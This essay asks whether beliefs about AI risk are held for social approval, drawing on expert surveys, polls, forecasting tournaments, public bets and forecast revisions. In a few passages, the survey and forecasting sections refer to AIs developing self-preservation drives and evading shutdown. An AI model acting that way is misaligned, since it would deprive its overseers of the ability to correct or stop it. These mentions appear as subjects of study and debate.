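Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Alexander would, however, accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research fell short. If Robbins is right, loyalty to opposing camps hasn't stopped them from reaching similar conclusions about policy.

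### What a debunking argument needs

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Suppose a young programmer called Maya moves to San Francisco, makes friends through LessWrong and comes to think that AI will probably cause human extinction. A critic might argue:

1. Maya believes this because her friends approve of it.
2. Her friends would approve just as much if it were false.
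3. Her belief is therefore unjustified.

To establish the first premise, the critic has to show that Maya would be less convinced without her friends' approval. Showing that they approve isn't enough, since she may have made these friends because she was already worried, or been persuaded by their arguments, which might also have persuaded her if she had read them alone.

Approval might also account for only part of her confidence. If the evidence she has seen supports a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and her friends' approval has raised her estimate to 60 per cent, the critic has a good case against the extra 50 points. Once she realises this, she should go back to 10 per cent rather than to zero.

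The second premise requires that her friends' approval has no connection to the truth. If a group endorses 80 per cent of the true claims it discusses and 80 per cent of the false ones, its endorsement is no evidence of whether a claim is true. If it endorses 80 per cent of true claims but only 40 per cent of false ones, its endorsement should double the odds that a claim is true. Someone who thought a claim had a 20 per cent chance of being true should then raise this to 33 per cent (from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 2). A group that admires people for finding mistakes may endorse true claims more often than false ones, which would give its members some reason to trust what it approves of.

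How closely social approval follows the truth depends on the claim as well as the group. Ethicists who praise a colleague for measuring errors in facial recognition can repeat the measurement. Doomers can't check a forecast of extinction before it is too late, and accelerationists can't check that AI will remain safe for the next 50 years, so both groups could approve of claims that are far from the truth without anyone noticing.

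The argument also works only if Maya has no other good reason for her belief. If she can now make a sound case for it, she is justified even if she first accepted it to please her friends. Some people who first accepted that the Earth goes round the sun to please a teacher later studied astronomy and learned the evidence for it.

Even if both premises are true, the belief may still be true. A broken fire alarm that rings at random gives no evidence either way about whether there is a fire. Suppose Maya's brother Sam joins a circle of accelerationists and comes to believe, only because his friends approve, that AI will probably not cause extinction. The critic's argument works equally well against his belief and Maya's. If it showed that both were false, extinction would be neither probable nor improbable, which is impossible unless the chance is exactly even.

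### Bulver's mother

In the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that refuting people is unnecessary. Anyone who says that people fear AI because they are male makes the same mistake as Bulver's mother.

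Lewis gives the example of someone who thinks he has a large balance at the bank. Others may suspect wishful thinking, but to find out they have to check his sums rather than study his psychology. If the sums are wrong, it may then be worth asking whether wishful thinking explains the mistake.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Coxon reported what people inside AI companies believe, and most readers couldn't check this, so they had good reason to ask what he might gain by saying it. The money he probably gave up makes it more likely that he was honest, though he could still be wrong about the danger. If he offers an argument whose steps readers can examine, they can judge it without knowing anything about him. The same goes for an investor's argument that regulation will delay cures, or an ethicist's data on facial recognition.

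The debunking argument also applies to the person who makes it. Suppose a columnist writes that doomers only want status. His readers enjoy the column and share it, and he loses nothing if he is wrong about doomers' motives. His belief about doomers meets Simler's conditions for a crony belief at least as well as their belief about AI does. Lewis made much the same point about the Freudians and Marxists of his day, who explained away other people's opinions by their causes and so undermined their own opinions too.

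The columnist could avoid this problem by finding evidence that applies to doomers but not to himself. For example, he could show that doomers become less worried when they move away from their friends, while critics of doomers keep their opinions wherever they live. Without such evidence, readers have as much reason to doubt his column as to doubt the doomers.

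## Whether AI positions follow group lines

If people hold opinions about AI to please a group, logically unrelated opinions should cluster, and people should agree with their group more than their evidence can explain. Surveys can show whether opinions cluster or follow party lines, but they seldom show why, because people also choose their jobs, friends and reading to suit what they already think.

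### Tools and agents

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study. People who care about AI safety may be more willing to answer questions about it, so the survey is a poor measure of how common each opinion is.

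Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

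These are the average ratings by profession. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
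| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers clearly differ from everyone else, but their averages come from ten people at most. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. Industry staff complained least about safety work, though we might expect them to complain most if they simply repeated what suits their employers.

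The two clusters fit the social explanation, since people in each profession have their own colleagues to please. But the clusters could also form because the opinions in them support one another logically, which opinions about guns and the climate don't. Someone who thinks AIs will have no goals has a reason to think they won't resist being turned off, and therefore that catastrophe is unlikely.

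A better test would use an opinion that has little logical connection to the rest. The statement about AI welfare comes closest, and Field reports that it was only weakly correlated with the other statements. This is evidence that logic, rather than social reward, links the other opinions, because a group that rewarded the whole set would link this one to them too. But safety researchers rated the statement a point higher than the other professions did, although Field describes support as similar across groups. Their community may approve of concern for AI welfare, or the concern may follow from expecting AIs to have goals, which makes it easier to imagine that things can go well or badly for them.

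People's beliefs also affect which jobs they choose. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe is more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI safety, so safety researchers would be more worried than other experts even if nobody's opinion changed after joining the field.

Experts may also disagree because they have read different things. Sixty-three per cent of them had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and seek power. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers (0.23²). The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors. Fifteen per cent of those who knew that term well or fairly well thought we can always turn off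 a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Scepticism could also be the cause, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

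To separate these causes, a researcher could send the same reading to applicants who narrowly got into such a fellowship and to those who narrowly missed, then track how worried each group became. If only those who joined became more worried, neither the reading nor their earlier opinions could explain it. But their new colleagues might have given them good arguments as well as approval.

The public shows a similar pattern. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in a range of countries who consider AI riskier also give more support to regulation that puts safety first. Most of them probably belong to none of the three camps, so they have no camp to please, and it is consistent to want more protection from something you think is dangerous.

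### Where the arguments divide

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analysed the reasons guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views on AI between 2018 and early 2026. The study used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones. Each premise was a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, or a value.

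The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled everything else. In one pair, LeCun argued that AI assistants will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate people, much as filters block spam, and that advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence safe would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

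The same was true of most arguments about extinction. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns in this table would match:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The small remaining share of root disagreements was about definitions. When guests discussed jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real.

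These results are some evidence against the view that AI optimists and pessimists disagree simply because they want different things. Within each topic, the two groups used a similar mix of premises, so there is also no sign that one side relies on values and the other on evidence.

These findings tell us much less about crony beliefs. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a belief, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Daniel Williams argues that people need respectable reasons for socially rewarded beliefs, so we should expect people with crony beliefs to cite causes and forecasts too. Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, so social reward can influence them more than it can influence beliefs about present facts. Podcast guests are also unrepresentative, because hosts invite people who can talk about their reasons for hours.

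Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity. New evidence that could have settled a disagreement about forecasts would then do little to resolve the conflict between groups.

### Are safety and ethics opposing sides?

The main factual claims of doomers and AI ethicists are compatible, though both groups often write as though the public had to choose between them. A facial recognition system can make more mistakes with black faces than with white ones whether or not a future AI escapes human control. If members of each camp deny the other's claims, their reasons can't be purely logical.

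Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of the collaborations on these papers stayed within one field.

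The figure of 83 per cent for collaborations within one field probably leaves out authors who work on both safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 27 per cent had worked only on safety, 22 per cent only on ethics and 51 per cent on both. With that many mixed authors included, four-fifths of collaborations could hardly be between people who work on only one subject. If they are left out, we would expect about 50 per cent of collaborations to stay within one field by chance, so 83 per cent still shows a strong separation. But the keywords may exaggerate how many authors work on both, because a safety researcher counts as mixed if a single paper also contains a term from the ethics list.

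Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few researchers having many co-authors rather than from any quarrel between the fields.

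Co-authorship shows who works together, but people who don't work together may still agree. Heart surgeons seldom write papers with dermatologists, yet they don't dispute the basic facts about skin cancer. Still, people in separate circles have different audiences to please, so the social explanation could apply here. Testing it would require asking members of each field whether they accept the other field's findings.

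People who call the choice between AI safety and AI ethics a false one point to the overlap in what the two fields study. Ethicists want companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and safety researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, so both need to make AI less opaque. Both also want people to be able to supervise it reliably. Roytburg and Miller add that many people in each field supported the 2023 call for a pause in research.

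The two fields do disagree. Ethicists complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming, while engineers complain that ethicists' calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. These disputes are mostly about what to do first and how. Someone could agree with the ethicists about priorities and still think extinction is possible.

### A quarrel among people who fear extinction

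If a camp enforces agreement, its members should rarely criticise one another over important questions. In November 2026, people who think AI could kill everyone argued fiercely in public about what to do.

In an essay, Scott Alexander argues against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Its supporters want companies that take the danger seriously to stop building more powerful AI, and their employees to resign, even if competitors carry on. Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to. If that fails, he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

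Many people on Alexander's own side objected. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. But he agreed that a global pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for that. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed that a company could pause and then resume training if nobody followed its example. LessWrong readers gave Irving's post a score of 438.

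Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had regarded Alexander as one of his heroes since he was a teenager. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he wrote that Alexander's fallback plan contradicts the principles of fair play he used to admire in Alexander's writing. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) also found Alexander's position distasteful, but noted how much criticism he was taking from people he respects, and said the number of critics shouldn't decide the argument.

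The quarrel is good evidence that this camp doesn't force its members to agree about strategy. It is weaker evidence that they are free to doubt the danger itself, because everyone involved accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe. Alexander is also one of the most admired writers in his community, so he risks less by annoying people than a newcomer would. We would learn more from someone with little standing who announced that the danger was small. If their friends were still friendly a year later, approval in that circle would not seem to depend on believing in the danger.

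Alexander and Buterin even disagree about what Alexander's group wants him to think. In Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Alexander believes that rationalists and effective altruists have reached a consensus in favour of SURA, which would make him a dissenter. Buterin thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have shifted towards small coalitions that try to win the race themselves, and he sees Alexander's view as part of that shift. Someone who belongs to several overlapping groups will nearly always agree with one of them. An accelerationist may quarrel with other accelerationists while agreeing with his investors, and an ethicist may break with her university colleagues while pleasing her followers online. An observer who chooses the group afterwards can therefore always find conformity, so a fair test has to name the group first.

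### Do voters follow their parties?

Most voters are outside these circles, but many support a party. In a paper for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein and her colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that expectations about AI's economic effects matched existing party divisions. They sorted respondents by what they expected AI to do to prices, jobs and skills. A significant portion thought it would harm consumers and replace workers instead of helping them. These people preferred policies that delay job losses, while the more optimistic preferred policies such as retraining (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

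The link between expectations and policies is logical, since retraining makes little sense to someone who expects AI to take the new job as well. The link with party is harder to interpret. A voter who already thinks companies cut staff whenever they can will expect them to use AI that way, and the same opinion may have led her to choose her party. The survey is also old. One of the researchers, in an article for Caltech, dates it to November 2023, when most people had used AI little or not at all.

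Differences between parties can also come from differences in work. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup surveys of American workers, reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared people with the same level of education, and it reversed when they also took account of occupation and industry, so the original gap does not show that Republicans distrust the technology.

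More recent polls show wide agreement on the danger. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 American adults polled in September 2026 said AI was developing too fast. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a late 2025 poll on whether AI would threaten the future of humanity.

| Opinion | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Gap |
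|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| AI will make people less lonely | 22% | 19% | 3 points |
| AI will make me more productive | 29% | 29% | None |

The parties differ less on the pace of AI than on Peterson and Iyengar's heated questions, where the gap was mostly 30 to 50 points. "Too fast" is the most likely answer from a supporter of either party. The parties barely differ on the belief closest to the doomers' own.

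Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. More than half of Republicans nevertheless say AI is moving too fast, so they are not just repeating his position. He may still have influenced some Republicans, since even more might have said so if he had supported a slowdown.

Democrats and Republicans differ on AI where it bears on older disputes. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Democrats care more about limiting AI's harm to the environment, and Republicans about competing with China. Alliance theory predicts this difference, because under that theory each party takes up the parts of a subject that suit its allies. But a voter who has worried about pollution for years would worry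 about data centres even without prompting from her party.

Politicians have broken party lines too. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Republican leaders failed twice to get such a measure into must-pass bills. The Senate vote exaggerates how much senators agreed, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Hanson would expect people to think about appearances in a public vote whose result is already known.

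Party lines on AI may still be forming. The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll on the reputations of large companies in which Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic were only one point apart. The head of the polling company said the other AI companies had all "shifted to the right", apparently meaning that Republicans' opinion of them had improved compared with Democrats'. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. His hostility might have kept Anthropic from shifting the same way, but the poll didn't include the company before 2026, so there is no earlier rating to compare.

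An experiment could settle what such polls can't by telling some people, chosen at random, that their own party's leaders support a slowdown and telling the rest that they oppose it. In a vaccine study, *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, corrections made people less afraid of vaccines only when the correction came from someone in their own party. Trust in their party could explain this result just as well as social reward could.

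A related experiment on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from August to November 2026. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. They are then asked to reflect on one part of their identity, such as their economic position, and to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The experiment can show whether reflecting on identity changes which problems people care about, but not whether it changes what they expect AI to do, because they state their expectations before they reflect.

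## Whether AI positions make predictions, attract bets and change with evidence

Nobody will be able to confirm that a forecast of human extinction came true, but people in each camp also make claims about the next few years. We can see whether they bet on those claims and whether they reconsider when events contradict them.

### What each camp expects to see first

This table gives one checkable claim for each camp, though not every member would accept it:

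| Camp | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers | AI companies will soon be able to replace their human researchers with AI | Years later, the companies still need them |
| Accelerationists | AI will make economies grow much faster than they ever have | AI keeps improving but growth stays near its usual rate |
| AI ethicists | A hiring tool now in use marks down some groups of applicants unfairly | Identical applications get the same score whatever name is on them |

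In August 2026, five people bet on the kind of growth accelerationists expect. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) require real US output per person to rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise must be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump won't count. Three people who expect this staked $60,000, and two who don't staked $240,000. The first side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent (60/300).

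One of the three is William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who fear AI. Very fast economic growth would count against people who think AI is overrated. It wouldn't show whether AI is safe, because doomers and accelerationists can both expect AI to transform the economy.

Many critics of AI also say that the industry is a bubble. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between Marcus and Remmelt. Remmelt thinks a crash is likely by 2029 because companies are spending too much on data centres, while Marcus expects gradual improvement and customers who keep paying. Remmelt also treats the bet as a hedge, since he would use his winnings to build a movement after a crash. He might therefore accept odds that he would refuse if he cared only about the money. Ethicists' main claims don't depend on a crash, since a biased hiring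 tool does the same harm whether or not its maker's shares fall.

### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in a tournament about dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events up to two years ahead. The organisers, a research group called the Forecasting Research Institute, asked them to make forecasts, write out their reasons and try to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

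| Chance by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humanity goes extinct, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as much as that would. The last row comes from a survey after the tournament. During the tournament, the experts who answered this survey had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 2 per cent, and the superforecasters who answered it had put it at 0.225 per cent. The experts' estimate was about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and still six times as high when both groups assumed that AGI was coming. Most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do, not whether it would arrive.

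Few participants changed their minds, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid them for persuading others. Social loyalty could be one reason. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader points out that about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, though some experts may have gone because they were already worried. One participant suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Others blamed the format, in which people exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply.

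The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward people for being right, so they paid them for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. They may be better forecasters, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have done well because they already knew one another's opinions.

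Very small probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("one in so many") rather than percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, most of whom had already thought about the subject. For the public, at least, such a figure is a poor measure of how likely a person thinks extinction is.

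### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, talked by video and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

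The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them were responding more to events than to the sceptics. They said they lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4.

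Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Still, for at least half of each group, there was a question whose answer would noticeably change their estimates. The institute gives the example of a worried person who starts at 25 per cent and thinks a certain result has a one in five chance of happening. Her estimate would drop to 6.2 per cent if it happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. Someone who held the belief only for social reward would have little reason to name a result that could lower her estimate so much.

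For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, as the social explanation predicts. But the institute thinks the more likely reason is that participants would assume their peers had learned something new. It hopes to separate the two influences in later work.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. Koçak and colleagues think the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, as in the podcasts they analysed. When the institute asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

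### Who had been right by 2025?

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, experts had given a 24.6 per cent chance to the progress that AI made on four tests, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6 per cent likely and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. After that result, someone unsure which group understood AI progress better should have shifted the odds towards the experts by a factor of almost four (8.6/2.3).

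Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate. Both were too hopeful about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. People who forecast well also gave much the same estimates of long-term risk as people who forecast badly.

We might expect a group that was generally careless about evidence to have a worse record, and neither the worried people nor the sceptics did. But Hanson and Caplan would expect people to be careful about questions that the organisers will soon score and less careful about questions set in 2100, so a good short-term record can't rule out a crony belief about extinction.

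The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the panel's answers from spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. Participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI by more than the experts had, raised their rating from 7.50 to 7.89, twice as big a change as the experts made. Superforecasters now expect AGI in 2047 if it comes this century, slightly earlier than the experts do.

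AI has continued to advance faster than the panel predicted. In April and May, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. On 8 May, an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in a test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that experts gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. An OpenAI model has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

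In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Experts put the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 62 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 70 per cent. An accelerationist who thinks the danger is exaggerated should give a much lower figure, and could turn out to be wrong within a few years.

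### How to bet on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so in 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky or his heirs must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI they controlled to end the world.

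The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky has to repay only if the world survives. Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world first, *d* the chance that the world survives but Yudkowsky doesn't pay, and *r* the yearly interest rate above inflation. Caplan could have invested his $100 elsewhere for 13 years, so he breaks even when:

200 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³

At 2 per cent interest, $100 would grow to about $129. If Yudkowsky is certain to pay, Caplan breaks even when the chance of survival is 129/200, which makes the chance of doom 35 per cent. The answer depends heavily on interest and on the risk of default:

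| Interest above inflation | Break-even chance of doom if Yudkowsky is sure to pay | Break-even chance with a 10% risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 44% |
| 2% | 35% | 28% |
| 4% | 17% | 7% |
| 5.5% | 0% | None: Caplan loses on average even if the world is safe |

Caplan expects to gain on average if he thinks doom is less likely than the break-even figure, and Yudkowsky does if he thinks it is more likely. At 2 per cent interest, Yudkowsky should want the bet if he means to pay and puts the chance of doom above 35 per cent. If Caplan sees a 10 per cent risk of default, he should want it only if he puts the chance of doom below 28 per cent. Caplan describes the bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. Ted Sanders, a reader commenting on Econlib (2017), thought it mattered most whether both sides would remember and bother to settle the bet.

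Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is therefore weak evidence of what he believes. If he would otherwise have borrowed at 10 per cent above inflation, Caplan's $100 was a cheap loan even if the world was certain to survive. He also had a reason to bet that was unrelated to profit. Caplan has a perfect record in public bets, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit that record to save the world.

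In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes making the same offer to Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, this loan is far more expensive. At 2 per cent interest, Colbourn gains on average only if he puts the chance of doom before 2030 above about 46 per cent. He also has a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, his opponent quotes him as expecting AGI within five years and giving it a 90 per cent chance of causing doom. The opponent puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year. Colbourn clearly keeps his opinion even when it could cost him money. But a large public bet also shows others how serious he is, so he may value it for more than the money.

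### What a refusal shows

Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that anyone who took such a view seriously would do so. This would be a fair point against someone nearly certain that the world would end by 2030, but it is much weaker against most people called doomers. Scott Alexander, for example, puts the chance of extinction from AI between 20 and 33 per cent. Even if all of that risk came before 2030, he would lose on average by accepting the terms Yudkowsky took, at 2 per cent interest. If he borrowed heavily, he would have at least a two in three chance of being alive to repay the debt.

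A doomer may also have little use for extra money, or prefer to spend his remaining years trying to prevent the disaster. Sceptics have reason to refuse too, because they would be lending money for years to someone who may never repay it. Refusing a bet on extinction is therefore poor evidence of insincerity on either side.

Bets on earlier events avoid most of these problems, so it would be more telling if someone made confident short-term predictions but refused every fair bet on them. Pinker, who turned down Alexander's debate, approves of such bets, and Caplan has made one with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky will win $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan thinks AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. But a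 bet, like payment for accurate survey answers, can test only whether people mean what they say.

### A forecast that moved in both directions

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), five authors described how AI might overtake people at almost everything by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. They made many of their predictions numerical so that they could grade them, and they have since revised their forecasts several times:

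| Date | New evidence | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | In 2025, AI had improved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario | At that pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | AI was getting better at programming faster than they had expected | Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
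| August 2026 | They had found new ways to estimate progress | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to | AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

The first revision is in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later raised the 65 per cent to about 75. The next two are in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

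The November change was the sharpest. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance that AI could replace human researchers before 2029 at only 50 per cent. He and his co-authors changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated how much Anthropic had speeded up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and all his co-authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

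These revisions went in both directions, and each time the authors named the evidence that had changed their minds, as people do when they are trying to be right. However, nobody questioned whether superhuman AI would be dangerous, just as nobody did in the dispute over whether careful companies should stop alone.

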